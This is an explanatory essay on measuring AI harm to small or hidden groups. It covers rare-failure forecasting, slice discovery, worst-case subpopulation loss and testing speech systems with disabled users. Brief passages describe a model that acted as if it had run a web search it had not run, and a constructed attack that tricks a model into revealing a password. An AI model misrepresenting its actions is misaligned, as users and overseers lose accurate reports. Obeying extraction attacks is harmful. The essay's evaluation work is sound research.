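Both corrections make real problems easier to miss. Suppose the invented team tests 30 people per group and compares each group's rate of lost payments with the usual 1.81 per cent. Three lost payments are enough to flag a group under the ordinary 5 per cent standard, but the Bonferroni correction requires four. A group with a true rate of 10 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of at least three lost payments and a 35 per cent chance of at least four.

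It therefore makes sense to correct only the confirmatory tests, using the number of groups retested, because a false alarm in the exploratory round leads only to more testing. The confirmatory tests also need fresh cases, because the worst of twelve results usually reflects some bad luck and so exaggerates the problem. The guardian result would remain significant after almost any correction. Its *p*-value of 2 in 100,000 passes the Bonferroni test even with 1,024 groups.

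### What a gap between groups means

Even a precisely measured and well-confirmed gap can mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* examines this problem in models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital.

Suppose every patient in one group has either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of returning, and every patient in another has either a 40 or a 60 per cent chance. Given only these probabilities, the best possible model predicts the likelier outcome for each patient, so it will be right for 95 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. The 35-point gap is not evidence that the model handles the second group's information badly, because that group's outcomes are harder to predict.

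Deciding whether a gap has such an explanation requires an assumption about what caused the groups to differ. The paper sets out four simple possibilities, and the right comparison depends on which one applies.

| How the groups differ | Example | Whom to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients differs, but the same details lead to the same outcome (covariate shift) | One group is older, and age raises the risk equally in both | People with the same details, if the model ignores group membership |
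| The same details lead to different outcomes (outcome shift) | One group has less help at home, which nobody records | People with the same risk score, if the model is as accurate as possible for each group |
| A condition is commoner in one group but looks the same in both (label shift) | A disease has the same symptoms everywhere but is more frequent in one region | People with the same true outcome, if the model ignores group membership |
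| A condition is equally common but looks different (presentation shift) | A heart recording that suggests disease in one group is normal in another | People with the same risk score, if the model is as accurate as possible for each group |

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can give more weight to the younger members of the older group until the two age profiles match. If the gap disappears, age explains it. But the scores alone don't show which row of the table applies, so people who know the field have to judge that. Real groups also often differ in several ways at once.

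Equal scores can also mislead, particularly when some people are missing from the data. Suppose the invented city measured harm by counting complaints. If only one in 22 people with guardians who lost a payment complained, but everyone else who lost one did, the recorded rate would be about 1.8 per cent for both groups. The city could not detect the difference in lost payments by analysing the complaints unless it knew or suspected that one group complained less.

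*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which develops a way to audit language models with fewer queries, cautions that a model can satisfy a fairness metric, even with tight bounds on the result, and still cause substantial harm that the metric doesn't capture. If two groups each lose 2 per cent of their payments but only one has savings to live on, they get equal scores even though the group without savings is more likely to be evicted.

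### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In the invented city, the failure is common within a small group, so anyone who asked the assistant a few guardians' questions would see it. Other failures are rare even among the people at risk. A chatbot might encourage a delusion in one conversation out of 50,000, and a test of a few thousand conversations would probably miss it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of rare failures from tests in which those failures never happen. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer may still have some chance of producing a dangerous one.

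1. For each test query, estimate its elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability of one specific answer directly.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean greater risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out *S*(ψ), the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line: log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
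4. Extend the line. One query in *n* scores above *Q* when *S* = 1/*n*, so *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.
5. Convert *Q* back to a probability: *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. The highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues had only a loose argument for expecting this pattern in language models, so the main support for it is that the forecasts often worked.

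Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks in size from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. On the fitted line used for extrapolation, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest query |
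|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% |

No query in the test had more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, but the forecast is that a million queries would include at least one that goes wrong almost a quarter of the times it is asked.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a chosen danger level and the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

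The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

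### The cost of estimating each probability

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use 10 to 20 times fewer samples by oversampling harmful answers, much as the invented city oversampled people. They alter the model's internals to make harmful answers more likely, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, the tester needs access to the model's internals and has to build a dangerous version of it.

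Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when they took only its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. This is a serious concern for groups whose members phrase things unusually, such as people writing in a second language, because tests in standard English may be a poor guide to the answers they will get.

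Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure from a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten is somewhat bad, one in ten of those is worse, and one in ten of those is severe, then one answer in 1,000 is severe. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this idea to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But they generate the prompts artificially, and they caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. These probabilities are better suited to comparing models.

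### When the vulnerable group is missing from the sample

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries came from the same population as the queries in real use, and left other cases to later work. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be much too low even when the tester samples perfectly at random. This can happen when a risky kind of query is common enough to turn up in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, because the line is then fitted only to the other queries.

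In a constructed example, users try to trick a model into revealing a password, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts are especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. A later test of the forecasting method used real prompts from chatbot users, marked as toxic in the dataset, to forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

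The guardian group, at 0.5 per cent, is almost as rare as the password attacks. If the invented team based its forecast on 200 random conversations, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none involved a guardian. The line would then describe people applying for themselves, although 1,000 of the year's 200,000 users would have guardians. For groups it has already named, the team could collect a few hundred conversations from each and fit a separate line, though nobody seems to have tested this.

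Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password example, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the error by a factor of about three. But the training data has to include the rare kind of query, so the method can't protect a group the developer has never heard of. They have trained only fairly small models, of up to 8 billion parameters.

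Real conversations are the best source for finding people nobody thought to include. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Software then counts how often the model misbehaves in the new replies. Across three releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

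These were rates for all users together. Williams and colleagues also had to leave out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. The forecast would therefore miss someone who uploads a letter about a stopped payment, or who opens a temporary chat because the subject is painful. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. This should help with rare failures in the conversations OpenAI can use, but it can't recover the excluded conversations.

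## Searching the data for groups nobody thought to name

A team can include extra people with guardians in its tests only if it already knows that having a guardian matters. If nobody has thought of a group, the system's failures on that group may still be in the test data, mixed in with its failures on everyone else, and software can help find them.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

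The researchers then measured the model's AUC separately on cases with and without a drain. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Cases with a drain raised the overall score because they made up 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test data. Those patients had already been treated and were at little risk, but the model did worst on patients without a drain, who could die if a doctor missed the diagnosis.

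Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain important subsets nobody has labelled. They found it in several medical imaging datasets, with relative performance differences of over 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

Experts can try to list and label every subset in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also read through the errors, which is how the radiologist found the drains, but somebody has to notice the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore tried using software to group similar images into clusters and compare their error rates. In the chest X-rays, 17 per cent of the images in a high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84 per cent in a low-error cluster, so an analyst comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. The same method found nothing useful in X-rays of bones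 and joints.

### Measuring the worst-off share of a population

A developer can also ask how badly the system treats the worst-off 5 per cent of people, whoever they are. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) show how to measure this in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. Their measure, the worst-case subpopulation loss, is the highest average loss among all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share of the population, such as 5 per cent. Loss can be any number that rises as the result gets worse. In the invented city, it is 1 for a user who loses a payment and 0 for everyone else.

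The developer has to choose two things. One is a set of attributes, *Z*, that can define a subpopulation, such as age, language and type of benefit. The average loss among people with the same attributes is their conditional risk, μ(*Z*). The other choice is the minimum share, α. A subpopulation *Q* counts if the whole population *P* can be split into *Q* and a remainder *Q*′, with *Q* making up a share *a* of at least α:

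*P* = *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q*′, where *a* ≥ α

There may be infinitely many such subpopulations, but the developer doesn't have to check them one by one. If everyone stands in line from the highest conditional risk to the lowest, the worst-case loss is simply the average over the first α of the line:

*W*(α) = average of μ(*Z*) over the share α of people with the highest μ(*Z*)

No other group can do worse, because replacing members or adding more would bring in people with the same or lower risk. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value-at-risk, to work out their average loss in the worst scenarios.

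Predicting doses of warfarin, a common blood thinner, shows why the choice of *Z* matters. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients to study models that predict it. When they broke down the models' errors by age and race together, they found large differences between groups that neither age nor race revealed alone.

They suggest basing α on the size of the smallest group the developer wants to protect. If the developer wants to protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, the smallest such group is 5 per cent of the warfarin data. With every recorded feature included in *Z*, the loss for the worst 5 per cent was as much as six times the average. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error was up to about two and a half times as large. All four kinds of model they tried had this problem, so switching to a more complicated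 one would not have solved it.

### Estimating the loss from test data

Nobody can observe conditional risk directly, since each person in the data either loses a payment or doesn't. Li and colleagues estimate it first and then measure the tail:

1. Divide the test data into several parts and set one aside. Use the rest to train a second model that predicts the loss from *Z*.
2. Apply this model to the part set aside, and average its predictions for the share α with the highest predicted risk.
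3. Correct the result by adding the average difference between those people's actual and predicted losses.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

The correction in step 3 effectively replaces the predictions with the actual outcomes for the people the second model selected. If that model selected the wrong people, the estimate will tend to be too low, so a high estimate is stronger evidence of a problem than a low estimate is of safety.

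Li and colleagues also used the measure to choose between four models that classify satellite images. All four were right about 60 per cent of the time on images taken up to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, this second model was right 56 per cent of the time, against 51 to 53 per cent for the others. All four did worst on images from Africa, but the second model was still the most accurate there, at 38 per cent against 31 to 33 per cent.

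### How a large α hides a small group

In the invented city, suppose the attributes identify everyone who applies through a guardian, and all other users face the same 1.81 per cent risk. The worst-off 5 per cent is then 10,000 people. It includes the 1,000 with guardians, 400 of whom lose a payment, and 9,000 others, of whom about 163 do. For any α of at least 0.5 per cent, the formula is:

*W*(α) = (0.005 × 40% + (α − 0.005) × 1.81%) / α

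| Minimum share α (invented case) | People | Lose a payment | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 563 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 1,106 | 2.8% |
| 100% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

At α = 20 per cent, the result is barely worse than the ordinary average, so a team that chose that value because it sounded cautious would have seen almost no sign of the guardian problem.

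If the team can't settle on an α, it can choose the highest loss it would accept and calculate the smallest α that meets that limit. Li and colleagues call this number α* and treat it as a certificate of robustness, where smaller is better. If the city would accept a loss of up to 10 per cent, setting *W*(α) to 10 per cent gives an α* of about 2.3 per cent, or roughly 4,700 people. The city could then correctly state that no larger group defined by the recorded attributes loses payments at an average rate above 10 per cent. That statement wouldn't cover the people with guardians, because their group is only about a fifth of that size.

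Lowering α to reach the worst-off 0.5 per cent takes much more data, because a random sample contains so few people from that group.

### Putting a name to the worst-off group

The people in the tail may have little in common, and nobody can work out whom to help from a figure like 5.6 per cent. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, add a step that describes these people. They imitated a real hospital model that warns when a patient is getting worse, and tested their version on 60,998 hospital stays. They chose 91 features that could define a group, including more than 80 illnesses.

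The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 for the worst-off 5 per cent. The researchers then used software to find simple rules, with up to three features each, that described the worst-off 10 per cent. This produced 13 groups, none larger than about 5 per cent of the patients. The model did worst on a group of 562 patients who had both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by more than one feature, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

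A search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two features found 748 poorly served groups, including all 13 on the shorter list. That list is less complete, but a doctor could read it in a few minutes.

### Clustering images and conversations

*BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that searching by recorded attributes works only if somebody recorded the right ones. Photographs and chat logs often come with few attributes or none, so researchers have developed slice discovery, in which software looks for groups of similar cases where a model does badly. A neural network first turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. The software then clusters these lists.

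In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used such representations, together with the predictions of the model they were testing, to sort medical images into 15 clusters. They fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. In a trial run, they added a fake hospital tag to some X-rays so that the model would learn to rely on it. The clusters revealed the resulting gap in accuracy, even though the software had no record of which images carried the tag.

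On real chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups with less than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with around 90 per cent for most groups. Breaking down the results by recorded details such as age and sex revealed no groups with accuracy that low, and the clusters didn't match those details well.

In a set of skin images, the model classified only 5 per cent of one cluster of 738 images correctly. Only 17 of these images showed cancer, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. This result is less striking than it sounds because the clustering used the model's own predictions and cancer was rare in the data. A cluster made up mostly of images the model had flagged as cancer would therefore have low accuracy almost automatically.

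When the data is text, a person can guide the search by saying whether selected examples belong to a group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on online comments, using software to select the examples it was least sure about and existing labels in place of a person's answers. For several groups, this worked about as well as using all the labels while needing only 2 to 10 per cent of them. A few hundred answers were enough to find comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that people disagreed with, were much harder to find. The invented team might have similar trouble finding guardians, since some write "my client" and others write "my mother" or just "I".

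### When the best model on average is worst for a hidden group

Developers often choose between models by average score, but models that do better on familiar data can do worse on a large part of the data from a new setting, such as another hospital. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each task, they trained hundreds or thousands of models, up to 4,200, and recorded which examples from the new setting each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of those examples on which the models that had done better in the original setting did worse.

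For chest X-rays, models' accuracy in the original setting and in the new one had a correlation of 0.86 over all the images. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The researchers found such reversals in every dataset they listed. The largest subset in each dataset ranged from 6 per cent of a collection of sketches to the three-quarters of the chest X-rays. The correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the subsets weren't just the hardest examples.

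Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This slightly overstates the result. The cut-off for a reversal was a correlation of −0.3, so models that did better on average tended to do worse on that data, but the top model wasn't necessarily the worst.

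The researchers confirmed the reversals with models the search hadn't used, but on the same images. They also struggled to describe what the images in a subset had in common, so a hospital couldn't easily tell whether a new patient belonged to one. The reversal didn't appear in general-purpose models with no training on the specific task, perhaps because the public data was already in their training data. A city buying an assistant can't train thousands of models, but it can compare two or three candidates group by group before it picks the one with the best average.

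### Checking a group on fresh data

Groups found by a search need the same confirmatory tests on new cases as the groups on the panel. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show how often a promising group can fail such tests. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, questions from two public benchmarks. An existing search program found groups of questions with high error rates in both.

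The researchers then applied a stricter check to 48 properties of the questions, such as length. For each property, they compared the error rates of questions with and without it. They also shuffled the labels among the questions many times to see how large a difference chance could produce. No property passed both parts of the check. The first part required a gap that was unusually large compared with those in the shuffled data. The second required a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions held back from the search.

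The model may still have had weak spots. The researchers had only 150 questions from one benchmark and 115 from the other, and in their simulations with samples this small, the check confirmed a real 15-point gap less than a tenth of the time. A team that fails to confirm a suspected group should therefore collect more cases before dropping it, especially if the possible harm is serious.

People can also misread a group that is real. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 people to look at groups of photographs and describe what an object-recognition model was getting wrong. The researchers then tested each description on new photographs. Participants were right more often when slice discovery had produced the groups than when they saw randomly chosen errors. But a description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely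 to be correct than one that fitted fewer, and people often described the same group differently.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often do badly on the group the software found but not on the complete group that the group's description suggests. This happens partly because the software selects for errors. It may put together ten snowy stop signs that the model missed, while the data contain 200 others that the model recognized.

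Suppose the hypothetical team's search finds 14 failed chats, most of which include the words "my client". The team writes down its guess, "professional guardians", and collects 100 new questions that fit it, without first checking which ones the assistant answers correctly. It also tries similar cases, such as a daughter asking about her father's pension. If the assistant fails on those too, the guess was too narrow.

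### Training the model to do better for the worst-off group

Once a developer has found a badly served group, it can try training the model to give extra weight to whichever group is doing worst. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested this on hospital records, for tasks such as predicting which patients would die or be readmitted. With few exceptions, neither this approach nor several simpler ones beat ordinary training for any group. The researchers suggested collecting more data from the group, or better information about it. When Subbaswamy and colleagues added training examples of patients with anaemia and lung disease, their model improved for that group and slightly for everyone.

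Later results for special training methods are mixed. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports gains on several image benchmarks, but all the methods it compares use group labels to choose the final model, which is little help with a group nobody has named. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a stronger version of ordinary training alone raised worst-group accuracy on most of the datasets listed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that most existing methods lost accuracy when the make-up of the minority group changed. A developer should try ordinary training with better data first, and retest the group whichever method it uses.

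### What no search can find

A search can't find people who aren't in the data. In the invented city, the team could cluster every chat and still not find the claimant whose caseworker used the assistant.

It also can't separate people by something nobody recorded. Suppose the city's data include only age and type of benefit, and people with guardians are spread evenly across both. Every combination of age and benefit then has a risk of 2.00 per cent, so the worst-case loss is 2.00 per cent whatever α the team chooses. A related attribute would help. If 4,000 users gave a contact address that wasn't the claimant's, and these included all 1,000 with guardians, the search would find a group with a harm rate of about 11 per cent, and somebody could then work out why. Clustering the chats might help too, but a guardian who types "which statements do I need?" looks like any other applicant. Oakden-Rayner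 and colleagues make a similar point about patients whose differences don't show up on an X-ray.

Finally, a search finds only the kind of harm that the score measures. If the city used satisfaction ratings as its loss, the search would lead the team to the least satisfied users, who might just dislike long answers. Wrong labels can also mislead a search. In the bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked only 60 per cent of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A model that correctly spotted the others would have been scored as wrong, so a search for errors could have pointed to patients the model was serving well.

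## Testing with disabled people

Disabled people are often missing from test data, so a search of the data won't find them. Collecting more data of the usual kind can lead a system to make its mistakes with higher confidence.

### A wheelchair that moves backwards

The best-known example comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design research centre at OCAD University in Canada. In *We Count*, a talk from the Covid pandemic, she describes testing machine learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. In 2015 she tested them on the case of a friend who travels backwards in her wheelchair, effectively but erratically. Every model would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back once they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models produced the same result with greater confidence,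 because they had learned from the data that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has seen *n* wheelchairs, all moving forwards, and estimates the chance that the next one will too as (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 wheelchairs the estimate is 95.5 per cent, and after 2,000 it is 99.95 per cent. The extra data improves the model's predictions for nearly every wheelchair user, but its estimate of the chance that the next one will move backwards falls from 1 in 22 to 1 in 2,002.

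The story is still an anecdote. The talk doesn't name the models or explain how Treviranus measured their confidence. Her earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), describes a friend called Adam who moves in the same way and predicts that machines will misunderstand him, but it doesn't mention a test. *Addressing disability and ableist bias in AVs*, a retelling by the disability rights group DREDF, adds a claim that isn't in the talk, that the system failed to recognize the woman as a person. DREDF also calls the evidence anecdotal. The mechanism is plausible enough to justify testing for it, but this evidence doesn't show how often it happens.

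### Why disability is hard to treat as one group

Evaluators usually look for bias by comparing a clearly defined group with everyone else. Treviranus argues that this method fails for disability because disabled people have nothing in common in the data except their distance from the average. A blind person, a person who stutters and someone who travels backwards in a wheelchair may have completely different problems with the same system.

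Many disabled people also don't tell a company or a public agency about their disability. Treviranus points out that people with very unusual needs are easy to identify even in data without names, and that asking for special treatment means giving up some privacy. A team that relies on a tick-box for disability will therefore miss some of the people it most needs to hear from.

Disability can also be temporary or vary from day to day. Almost all Canadians will experience a disability at some point in their lives, according to Treviranus (2017). In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter. Most rated their stuttering as mild to moderate, but most also said it got much worse in formal or high-pressure situations. A conversation about a stopped payment is presumably such a situation, so a friendly test session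 may make a voice system look better than it is.

Choosing testers by how they use the system is more practical than choosing them by diagnosis. Some people listen to the screen instead of reading it, some dictate, some need more time, and some depend on another person to type.

### What web guidelines leave out

Web developers can check a site against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the standards body W3C first published in 1999. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) tested how well the 2008 version matched the problems blind people had. Thirty-two blind people did everyday tasks on 16 websites, such as booking concert tickets or finding out about council tax. Ten people tried each site, describing aloud what they were doing and rating the severity of each problem.

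The participants ran into 1,383 problems, and the guidelines covered only 50.4 per cent of them. For 8.4 per cent of all the problems, the site had already followed the relevant guideline. Full compliance by every site would therefore have removed at most 42 per cent of the problems.

Many of the uncovered problems were about finding information. Users followed a sensible link and it wasn't there, or they eventually found it somewhere odd. In other cases the official solution didn't suit the people it was for. A site could meet the basic standard for video by providing a written description, but blind users wanted a spoken description that played with the video.

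The guidelines are still worth following, because sites that broke more of them tended to cause more problems for each user. The share could be different today, since W3C has revised the guidelines and only four of the 16 sites met even the basic level. But an earlier British investigation that Power and colleagues cite, covering 100 websites and people with a variety of disabilities, found much the same, with the guidelines of the time leaving out 45 per cent of the problems.

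### Speech recognition for people with aphasia

Speech recognition has much better evidence on disabled users than most kinds of AI, partly because researchers can run the same recordings through many systems. Koenecke and colleagues used such recordings to find that OpenAI's Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia than for a control group. They suspected that pauses were largely responsible. On average, 41 per cent of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15 per cent for the control group. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 clips in which Whisper had invented text through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. A buyer who had tested the systems on a few of these clips before choosing a supplier could have avoided the problem.

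In a broader follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers tested six companies' systems on 321 speakers with aphasia and 216 without. The average word error rate was 7 per cent for speakers without aphasia, 13 per cent for those with fluent aphasia, who speak in sentences but use wrong words or sounds, and 21 per cent for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. It reached 31 per cent for the most severe type, though only 12 speakers had it. Whisper ranked third of the six systems on the mildest type and last on the most severe, so anyone choosing a system from a ranking based on all speakers with aphasia could have picked the wrong one for some of them.

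These transcripts date from October 2023, and some of the systems have improved since. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, invented no harmful text on the recordings that had previously caused problems, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. But the underlying weakness has persisted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40 per cent of audio clips that contained no speech.

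A careful tester can easily hide a failure. In the audit, Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, so Mei and colleagues switched to a setting that kept transcribing. That was reasonable for comparing word errors, but the published error rate doesn't include the speech from people with aphasia that the default setting would have missed.

### Stuttering, slurred speech and the newest systems

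For people who stutter, a speech recognition model's error rate depends on what counts as a correct transcript. Someone dictating a letter wants "I want to go", but a speech therapist may need every repeated word and "uhmm". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 models on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter and scored each model both ways. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 was the best at recovering the intended words, with an error rate of 13.9 per cent, followed by Whisper large-v3 with 16.1 per cent. Another NVIDIA model was the best at recording exactly what people said but fifth at recovering the intended words.

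Developers can find out what kind of transcript disabled people want by asking them. All six people with aphasia who answered Mei and colleagues' question preferred the transcript with all the fillers and repetitions removed. The choice mattered because Whisper beat Amazon's system when the researchers left the transcripts mostly uncleaned, but Amazon's system did better when they cleaned the transcripts thoroughly.

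The largest recent test covers dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that can make speech slurred or slow. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 25 systems on 11,218 recordings that clinicians had rated for severity. The best system, Qwen3-ASR, had an average error rate of 13.4 per cent.

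| Severity rating | Recordings | Error rate of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal range) | 2,519 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% |

The average looks respectable because 86 per cent of the recordings are in the two mildest categories. The last row has too few recordings to give a precise rate, but the earlier rows already show the trend clearly. The cause of the dysarthria also made a large difference. The same system got 7 per cent of words wrong for people with Parkinson's disease and 33 per cent for people with cerebral palsy.

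Moure and colleagues gave ten of the models information about the speaker's diagnosis and speech, which generally made no difference or made the transcripts worse. Further training on recordings of dysarthric speech worked much better, cutting one model's error rate from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent on speakers who were not in the training recordings. That model still got about 62 per cent of the words wrong in the 21 most severe recordings.

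Error rates calculated only from recordings of a company's own users also leave out people who have given up on the technology. In Toyin and colleagues' survey of people who stutter, about 42 per cent didn't use voice-based AI at all. Those who did often complained that voice assistants stopped listening when they got stuck on a word or paused.

### Can experts or simulations stand in?

A team with little time may prefer to have experts check the system or to simulate disabled users. Both methods find real problems, but their usefulness depends on how much they miss.

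Power and colleagues cite an experiment in which accessibility experts checked web pages against the guidelines. The experts missed 32 per cent of the true problems, and a fifth of the problems they reported weren't real. Less experienced evaluators did worse. In another study they cite, blind and sighted people had many of the same problems, but blind people rated them significantly more severe. A sighted tester may notice a confusing link and record it as minor, not realizing it would stop a blind user from finishing the task.

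Simulation works best when the developer already knows what goes wrong. *ASTER* (2023) generated audio that imitated common patterns of stuttering, then compared how commercial systems handled it with how they handled fluent audio. Mei and colleagues made small edits to recordings, such as adding a few seconds of silence. Whisper then invented text 85 times for speakers with aphasia and 65 times for speakers without it. Anyone can run this test in an afternoon, but the researchers knew to try silence because they had studied recordings of real people.

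A simulation is also a poor source of error rates. *AphaVoice* (2026) generates artificial aphasic speech. Its developers judged the speech partly by whether speech recognition had an error rate on it close to 38 per cent, their target for matching real aphasic speech. A company that used this speech to estimate its own error rate could largely be reproducing that target. Language models instructed to play disabled users raise similar doubts.

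Developers may also need simulation less than they think. Toyin and colleagues found that researchers were putting a lot of effort into building large synthetic datasets of stuttered speech, although the people who stutter in their survey were very willing to donate recordings.

### Running the sessions

The simplest way to find testers is through organizations that disabled people already belong to. Mei and colleagues recruited seven people from a weekly conversation group at Boston University for people with aphasia. The researchers first trained in supported conversation so that participants could understand the study and give meaningful consent.

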